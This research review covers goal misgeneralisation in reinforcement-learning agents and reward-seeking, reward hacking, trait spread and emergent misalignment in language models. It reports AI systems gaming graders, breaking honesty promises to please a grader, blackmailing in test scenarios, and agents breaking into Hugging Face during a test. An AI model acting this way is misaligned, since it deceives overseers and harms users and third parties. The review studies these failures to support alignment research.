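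The evidence no longer supports a general rule that supervised training leads models to memorise and reinforcement learning leads them to generalise, though the question is not fully settled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which supervised training made later reinforcement learning less effective, and others in which the two worked best in sequence. It also reports that software errors caused some of the apparent advantages of alternatives to that sequence.

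### New results in mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems could solve problems whose answers no training text contained. In November, they solved long-open problems in optimisation, the study of finding the best value of a quantity under given constraints.

Stored answers cannot explain these results. The systems must have combined definitions, known theorems and methods of proof in ways that nobody had written down. This takes far more than joining two facts about an invented person, and it shows that AI systems can combine what they know in new ways despite failures such as the reversal curse.

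The results show much less about the mechanism. A system might derive its steps from a compact internal model of the mathematical objects in a problem. It might instead have a very large collection of rules about which technique tends to work in which situation, and find a proof by trying many steps and discarding those that fail. The arithmetic circuits show that rough rules can combine into exact answers even without this checking. But those circuits come from much smaller models that had to answer immediately, so they are weak evidence about systems that can work on a problem at length.

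## Experiments on which goals small agents learn

An accurate model of the world is useful for many goals. A taxi driver who knows every street in Manhattan can use that knowledge to reach the passenger's destination or to run up the fare. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must know the causal structure of its environment to cope with every intervention, but they took the agent's goal as given.

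Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. In such an environment, a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that competently pursues the unintended goal outside those situations.

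In one example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's opinion earn the same reward. The two goals diverge on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. The proof shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. How likely it is depends on the inductive bias of the training method, which has to be measured by experiment.

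### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun has this kind of ambiguity because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

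An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A success rate above half is therefore weak evidence that an agent is aiming for the coin.

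Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, had learned to value reaching the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave high values to positions near the end, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times.

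In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term more strictly. They also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which they would test by checking whether a little extra training is enough for it to do so. An agent that had never learned to recognise a coin away from a wall might fail this condition, and it would then lack an ability rather than have the wrong goal.

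### Variety that separates two goals

CoinRun levels differ in their platforms, enemies and obstacles, and training on more of them makes agents more competent on new levels. But this variety doesn't help an agent learn which goal its designers intended. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end earn the same reward, so no level favours the intended goal, whether there are 10,000 levels or a million.

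Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2 per cent of the levels, or 200 of them. If an agent heading for the end touches the coin by accident in about half of these, it loses the reward on about 100 levels, or 1 per cent of the total. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising 2 per cent of the levels was enough to make agents pursue the coin much more reliably, and that randomising more helped further.

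Slightly varying a goal's location during training may not be enough to stop agents from relying on that location. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

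It can be hard to predict which kind of variety in training will help. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters. Agents could also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no reward. When training episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was a good policy throughout. In a 200-step test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Longer training episodes solved the problem because they included periods without monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

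### Selecting levels by regret

If levels where two goals require different behaviour are rare, a developer can try to find them automatically and train the agent on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does this by selecting levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team had used a similar method to make agents more competent.

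Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. A policy of always going to the corner has a regret of 0 in those mazes and 1 in the other maze. If mazes are selected at random, the average regret is only 0.001, which training might never correct. A method that selects the maze with the highest regret will keep choosing the exception until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

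Selecting the mazes with the lowest scores would not work as well, because some mazes have no route to the cheese. Even the best policy scores nothing in those mazes, so their regret is zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes this way in one of their games, about 80 per cent of them were impossible to solve.

They prove two results, using scores between 0 and 1:

- Suppose a share α of the training levels separates the goals, and training stops within ε of the best average score. If α ≤ ε, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can be good enough for training to stop. If a share β of later levels separates the goals, and pursuing the wrong goal costs more than C on each, this policy's average score falls short of the best possible by more than βC.
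- Suppose training instead brings the agent's highest regret on any level to within ε of the lowest achievable value. The agent's average score is then within ε of the best possible on every mixture of those levels.

The second proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Such an agent could in principle act optimally on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret on any mixture of levels. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. It also covers only levels that the selection method can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct on the levels that distinguish the goals.

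Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Collecting every key was a good policy in most training levels because they had few keys and many chests, but it wasted time when keys were plentiful.

When training levels were selected at random, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals, while about 1 per cent was enough in the dish game. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game at 1 per cent. The best method also made edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the highest possible score exactly. It succeeded in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

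Developers usually can't calculate a level's highest possible score, so the practical version used the best score any agent had reached on that level during training. In the key game, agents rarely reached a high score by chance when there were few chests, so this estimate was too low and the method overlooked useful levels. The version that edited levels then did worse than random selection.

A selection method also can't select levels that never occur. Editing levels could solve this only when the edits could change the feature that distinguished the goals, such as the position of the cheese. Developers therefore don't have to know which wrong goal an agent might learn, as long as they let the relevant feature vary.

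Longer training was only a partial substitute for regret-based selection. In the dish game, random selection eventually worked when one level in 1,000 was a separating level. When separating levels were rarer, agents trained with random selection for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Like the image classifiers, agents in the dish game favoured a feature that was easy to extract. The researchers had repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input. When they included it only once, even random selection was fairly robust with few separating levels.

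### Colour, shape and the random seed

When two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training level, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

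In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a less general explanation. A digital image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by its red values or its green ones. If it relies on green, it can detect a yellow gem but may barely detect a red line.

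The researchers tested this with agents that had trained on a yellow line against a black background. Roughly half of these agents preferred a green line to a red one, and the rest preferred the red. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to a red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents, so something else also affected their choices.

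The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and their training mazes. They were about equally good at the training task, but the seed could change which object they pursued in the test. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both moved competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A preference found in a single agent may therefore not reappear when the developers repeat the training.

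### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained small convolutional networks to find a coloured shape in 8×8 mazes. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. The twelve possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

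Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each, then copied these agents and trained each copy on a second goal, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents had a distractor in at least some of their training mazes. A distractor is a second visible object that does not affect the reward.

In the test, every maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. Training did not require an agent to have consistent preferences among these objects.

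To check whether each agent's preferences were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for that agent. The difference between two scores determines the odds that the agent will choose one object over the other. If an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, the scores imply that it prefers A to C by 9 to 1. If it preferred C to A instead, no set of scores would fit. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7 per cent of the predictions were correct.

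The scores revealed several patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.
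- A feature that appeared in both goals became more important, and it limited learning about the new feature. After training on a red diamond, an agent trained on a red cross learned to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The last pattern means that reversing the order of two goals can change the result when they share a feature.

### Latent policy gradients

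Brown and Young propose a simple model of how these preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object o is

v(o) = φ(o) · Sw

where φ(o) is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape. S is a table, fitted to the data, that determines how strongly each feature is learned and how much learning about one affects another.

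For a goal with value v, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it before time runs out is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The model simulates training by changing w to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p below 1, much as real agents remain imperfect. J is largest when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training on a goal brings its value to 1.43 and its predicted success rate to 81 per cent.

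Training on a goal g also changes the value of every other object o, by

(1/τ − v(g)) × K(o, g)/K(g, g)

where K(o, g) = φ(o) · SSᵀφ(g) measures how similar the two objects are for this kind of network. The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise, and the fraction is the share of that rise that passes to the other object.

Take an untrained agent whose goal will be a red cross. With the fitted parameters, the red cross starts at −1.38, a success rate of 20 per cent, so its value has to rise by 2.82. Its similarity to itself is 12.57, and its similarity to a blue cross is 7.87. The blue cross therefore gains 2.82 × 7.87/12.57 = 1.76. A red diamond has a similarity of only 3.66 and gains 0.82. Applying the same formula to an agent that trains on a red diamond first gives the last column:

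| Object | Value before training | After red cross | After red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| Red diamond | −1.76 | −0.94 | 1.86 |

The model predicts that the agent trained only on the red cross will prefer a blue cross to a red diamond by about 4.5 to 1 (e^1.51). It predicts that the agent trained on the red diamond first will prefer the red diamond by about 14 to 1, although both agents finished their training on the same goal.

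The formula also explains why the first goal limits learning about crosses. Training on the red diamond raises the value of all red objects, so the red cross already has a value of −0.04 when the second stage begins. That value has to rise by only 1.47 instead of 2.82, and other crosses gain about half as much as they otherwise would.

### Predicting new kinds of training sequence

The model has 57 fitted parameters, which all the agents share. To test whether it had captured something general, Brown and Young fitted it to simple training sequences and used it to predict the results of more complex ones. The table gives the prediction error, which is zero if the observed frequencies of reaching the first object, the second or neither match the predicted chances exactly, and grows as they differ more.

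| Model | Fitted on one goal, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| Only the last goal matters | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Both goals matter, but not their order | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |

The model could not have learned from the single-goal agents how a second goal interacts with a first. Even so, its error on two-goal agents was about half that of treating every option as equally likely. It also did much better than assuming that an agent pursues only its latest goal.

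But the model that accounts for order was only slightly better than the version that ignores it. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture how order matters. Even when fitted on all the data, the model had an error of 0.151. Scores fitted separately to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092, so it may be possible to predict preferences better from training history.

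Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. The results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some individual agents' preferences would change with a different seed. The general patterns are more reliable because they come from averages over many related agents.

### From coloured shapes to other goals

Brown and Young's experiment shows that goal generalisation can be predictable even when the training reward leaves the goal ambiguous. Predicting it requires knowing which features the network learns easily and which it treats as similar, and those facts probably won't carry over to other systems. Convolutional networks are known to favour shape when classifying images, and a different architecture or way of presenting the maze could change the result, as the agents trained on yellow lines illustrate.

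The method could apply more widely, but it would need a suitable list of features. In the mazes, every possible goal is a visible object with one of four colours and one of six shapes, and in the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to measure how features interact, but developers of a large system can't train hundreds of copies for this purpose. They also may not know which features distinguish the goals the system could learn. For instance, nobody has a similarity table for giving correct answers and giving answers that an evaluator will accept.

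It is also unclear whether these agents represent goals at all. Brown and Young inferred preferences from which object an agent reached first, and Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. An agent that moves towards anything with strong green values could have consistent preferences without planning to reach a particular object. A system that represented its goal and planned how to achieve it might generalise differently, even if it behaved similarly in these mazes.

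## How the goals of language models generalise after training

Unlike the agents in the coloured mazes, a language model could learn goals about its own training. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, and a program called a grader tests each answer and assigns the reward. The model could learn separate habits for each kind of project. It could also learn to write what the user needs, or to work out what the tests check and write code that passes them.

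Training a model on more coding projects makes it harder for the model to store separate habits for each project, much as adding tasks made memorising harder in the regression experiments. But the model could generalise by learning either to write what the user needs or to pass the tests, and both earn the same reward whenever the tests check what the user needs. Pressure to generalise therefore doesn't favour the intended solution, and where the tests miss something the user needs, training favours passing the tests.

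A weak grader can favour memorising. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), language models had to work out a logical rule from examples, but the grader checked only whether their answers labelled the examples correctly. Reinforcement learning led the models to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule.

### Reward-hacking and reward-seeking

Reward-hacking means getting a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other:

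| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as intended | Solves a coding task without considering its score | Could fake the test results but expects the grader to notice, so solves the task |
| Acts in an unintended way | A game-playing agent steers its boat in circles because this earns points | Concludes that faking the test results will score higher, and does so |

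A model that solves the task only because it expects the grader to notice cheating looks well behaved in training, but it may behave differently when it thinks the grader is absent or easy to fool. Meinke thinks this explains an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action. METR, an organisation that investigated the break-in, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This fits Meinke's explanation, but one incident can't show how training produced the motive.

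Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training would favour equally. Ruling out reward-seeking would therefore not show that a model has the intended goal.

### A race between habits and reward-seeking

A model can also earn high rewards without ever representing reward. In the extreme case, it stores a table of good actions for every training environment. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a mathematical toy model to ask when reward-seeking would win instead. The toy model divides a language model's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills, which are ways of doing well in a particular environment. Three quantities determine which becomes more common:

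- The *skill gap* is how much more reward the language model earns when it reasons about reward than when it relies on local skills.
- *Learnability* is how fast each approach improves with practice. The approach that the language model uses more often gets more practice.
- *Transfer* is how much learning in one environment carries over to others. The tendency to reason about reward, the skill of doing so and the local skills can all transfer to different degrees.

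In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat local skills if it starts with an advantage and local skills improve slowly, or if the two start equal and reward-seeking improves faster. Under the toy model's assumptions, either approach could eventually earn the full reward, so the outcome depends on which reaches it first.

A simplified example with two environments shows why transfer matters. Suppose a language model reasons about reward in 5 per cent of its answers (odds of 1 to 19), and this earns 0.4 more reward than using its local skills. Each round of training raises the logarithm of the odds by the current gap in reward, and practice of the local skills then closes 20 per cent of that gap. The gaps are 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which add up to 0.4/0.2 = 2. The odds therefore grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the model ends up reasoning about reward in 28 per cent of its answers.

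Now add a second environment with the same starting values, and suppose 80 per cent of each rise carries over to the other environment:

| Training | Total rise in log-odds | Final share of reward-seeking answers |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.4/0.2 = 2.0 | 28% |
| Two environments, local skills do not transfer | 0.4 × 1.8/0.2 = 3.6 | 66% |
| Two environments, local skills also transfer at 80% | 0.4 × 1.8/0.36 = 2.0 | 28% |

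In the last case, practice in each environment also improves the local skills in the other, so the gap closes by 36 per cent per round and the advantage disappears. In this example, a second environment helps reward-seeking only if the tendency to reason about reward transfers better than local skills do. Unlike the full toy model, the example leaves out improvement in the skill of reward-seeking itself.

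When a model trains on more environments, reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting probability. *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight line when the number of environments needed is plotted against that starting probability on logarithmic axes. The same pattern appeared in simulations where environments differed and learning transferred more between similar ones. These results assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as environment-specific skills.

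Readers of the post questioned several assumptions. One pointed out that the toy model ignores how hard it is to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward works only by drawing on local skills, it may be easier to improve those skills directly. But if it can replace many local skills, it may become dominant however rare it was at first. Another reader thought that goals specific to one context might make the best strategies in that context easier to learn.

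Another commenter noted that wide transfer doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful skills such as arithmetic, which also transfer widely. Variety could also help a model generalise a habit of working out what the user wants. Whether this habit or reward-seeking becomes stronger would depend partly on how often the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

### Variety with a fixed amount of training

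*Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in small, controlled experiments before trying to predict the results of large training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more formal framework for such measurements. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models.

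The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Adding environments while training on each for just as long is a different case, because it increases total computation.

The two-environment example shows how such an effect might arise. Ten rounds in one environment raise the log-odds by 1.79, which takes the share of reward-seeking answers from 5 to 24 per cent. If the developers instead spend five rounds on each of two environments, and only the tendency to reason about reward carries over between them, the log-odds rise by 2.42 and the share reaches 37 per cent. The rise is larger because each set of local skills gets half as much practice, so the skill gap takes longer to close. If the developers stopped after two rounds in total, the two methods would give the same result.

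This prediction complicates the usual advice to vary the training data. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin in a different place were enough to distinguish the intended goal from the agent's shortcut. But a competent reward-seeker would also go to the coin if that earned reward. Training can distinguish reward-seeking from the intended goal only in situations where the reward differs from what the designers want, and there it favours the reward-seeker.

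### Traits that spread with rewarded ones

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward does not depend on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. They give each answer a score s for how strongly it shows a trait, and they call the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability ω. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

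ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The first term is the covariance between the two quantities, which is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely. The second term covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because an unchanged answer keeps its score.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 70 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. The model then agrees with the hint half the time. If a training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8, the model will agree with the hint 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 54 per cent of the time.

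Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints of varying accuracy. They rewarded only correct answers, then checked whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer:

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 at each level |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
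| 90% | 2 of 3 |

If hints are right half the time, a model that always follows them earns only half the available reward. The same kind of model learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly when trained without hints. In at least one run, the model therefore ended up using a shortcut that earned less reward than doing the arithmetic would have, probably because following the hints was easier to learn.

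The equation's estimates of the change in hint-following were within 0.016 of the measured values, averaged over runs. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of another model as it learned to solve word problems. They trained only the later layers so that the features' scores for a given answer could not change. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active.

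The equation is this accurate partly because it is an exact identity. Calculating ω requires the model from after the training step, so researchers can use the equation to explain a change that has already happened, but not to forecast the rest of the run. The experiments still show that unwanted traits can spread even when the reward is correct. But a trait that appears in none of the model's answers cannot spread this way, so the outcome also depends on what the model did before training.

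### Asking whose preference a model follows

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves like one whose goal is to help its user when the grader rewards what the user prefers. To tell these goals apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one way of writing a list in code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the code they wrote.

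The experiments used documents because a model might disbelieve a strange statement in its prompt or recognise it as a test. The grader's and users' preferences also had to conflict. In early trials, models that learned only the grader's preference could infer that users shared it, so following it did not show whom the models were trying to please.

If R is the rate at which a copy writes code in a certain style, the measure is

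Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, user does not) − logit R(user prefers it, grader does not)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader. To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for each.

They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, although the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

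One evaluation made the models choose between completing a task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. Each set of documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The early result is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made broken promises much less common. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

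Reward-hacking also seems to increase reward-seeking. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. But the evidence comes mainly from coding, where reinforcement learning is intensive and there are many clues about the grader. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency whose strength can vary with the situation, so a model that follows the grader's preference when coding may not do so in conversation.

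### Why Olmo 3 gave a different result

In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding in Olmo 3 and found no comparable effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking answers.

The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. The o3 run probably involved much more of it, over a wider range of tasks. *Physics of RL* predicts that reward-seeking may not take over when there are too few environments. Another result on Olmo makes this explanation more plausible. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work that compared two versions of the model differing only in about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning. The version with more training mentioned roughly twice as often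 that it might be taking a test. A model needs some awareness of graders before it can try to please them, though it can notice a test without trying to please the grader.

The starting models also differed. Before this stage, Olmo's developers had trained it on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, which may have made reward-seeking rarer. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how early differences between models grow during reinforcement learning. If Olmo rarely reasoned about graders at the start, training would have had few answers with that reasoning to reinforce.

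The method may also have failed to measure a real tendency in Olmo. A weaker model might learn the invented facts without using them in its code, or might not connect the grader in the documents with its own training. Højmark and colleagues found that even their models often failed to recall the facts in some environments. Researchers could check the method by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader and seeing whether the method detects it. Comparing checkpoints from a much longer run would test whether the amount of training matters. Until then, the Olmo result is good evidence against the idea that training with verifiable rewards always produces a strong reward-seeker, but only weak evidence about larger runs.

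### Training meant to instil values

Developers also train models directly to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) examined what older Claude models learned from the examples used in this kind of training. It tested the models in fictional situations where they could act against people's interests, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced.

Training a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test where the model itself faced a dilemma. This transfer was surprising because the dilemmas in the training conversations were the users' own. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on situations like those in the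 test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

A model trained on cases like the test could learn a narrow rule, such as never threatening an engineer in an email. Conversations about other people's dilemmas share fewer details with the test situation, so a rule tied to those details would not help. The model may also learn from explanations which considerations matter, much as sentences about shape led reinforcement-learning agents to choose by shape. The comparison is consistent with this account but does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the training sets also differed in format and subject.

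OpenAI's work suggests that the effects of directly rewarding good behaviour can also generalise widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios from fields including health, science and education to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. In over 80 per cent of cases across more than 50 benchmarks, the trained models did better than a baseline given the same amount of computation. The gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

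This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because training on varied cases from many fields is different from training on cases that resemble one test. But it suggests that written explanations are not the only way to get broad improvements.

It is unclear how far the OpenAI result extends to other models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced its main findings on GPT-OSS-20B with open data, including better behaviour in new fields and more resistance to prompts that asked for a harmful persona. But they got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve those models, which may also have had less room to improve.

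Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both this judgement and the successful experiments can be right, because a benchmark average may improve while behaviour in some situations stays the same, and because researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked than methods that failed.

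A reward-seeking model may also do well on each benchmark by working out what the evaluator wants, and adding more benchmarks would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against bad behaviour could change only its beliefs about what earns reward in certain settings. Researchers could use their method to test a model with good scores by teaching it that graders no longer value honesty but its developers still do, then checking whether it stays honest.

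### When narrow training has broad effects

Bad behaviour can generalise widely too. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should rule over humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the training prompts said that the user wanted insecure code for a computer-security class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

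Reward hacking can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found broader misalignment in models that had learned to exploit Anthropic's training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports this misalignment in open models. One of the most misaligned was a small Olmo model that had first been trained on synthetic documents. The failed replication on Olmo 3 therefore does not mean that Olmo models are immune to broad changes from reinforcement learning.

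Training a model only to write bad code can also change its behaviour on many other subjects, even though a narrower change would fit the data equally well. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions using bad medical advice. They got a model to give bad advice only about medicine by penalising changes to its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted towards general misalignment. For a weight change of a given size, the general solution also fitted the training data better, and it was less sensitive to random disturbance.

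A language model trained to give harmful medical advice can become harmful on other subjects too. The pretrained model already represents people who give many kinds of harmful advice. A single change that makes it act more like them may be easier to learn than being harmful only in medicine, which requires the model to distinguish between subjects. This resembles the explanation of grokking in which a network learning arithmetic adopts a general circuit because it achieves the same result with smaller weights. In both cases, pressure towards a simple solution would explain why the network generalises beyond its training examples.

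Soubki and colleagues suggest that traits spreading together could also produce emergent misalignment, but they did not test this. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on comparing narrow and general solutions. Their equation describes how training favours answers that share a trait, and the comparison helps explain why the same change affects unrelated questions.

One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting. Like the computer-security prompts, this can weaken the link between the behaviour and malicious intent. Højmark and colleagues call it only a partial solution, because the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

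### Knowledge of the grader and the use of that knowledge

Most of these findings are about what a model tends to do, not how it represents the world. Following a wrong hint does not show whether a model can do the arithmetic. A model that gives worse medical advice after fine-tuning may know as much medicine as before. Studies of beneficial traits and advice on dilemmas also measure changes in behaviour without testing whether the model's understanding of a situation changed.

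Reward-seeking is more closely connected to world models because a model has to represent something about its grader to pursue the grader's approval. When Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about the grader, the model's choices changed too, so it was using those beliefs. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were hard to exploit. Editing the activations to weaken the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

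These results show that models represent facts about graders and use them. They don't show that models have a full relational world model, which would also represent how different actions change the grader's verdict. A model with one could predict what an unfamiliar grader would reward, and so be better at seeking reward. Learning how the world is structured can therefore make an unintended goal generalise better, and *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training could strengthen both the world model and the goal.
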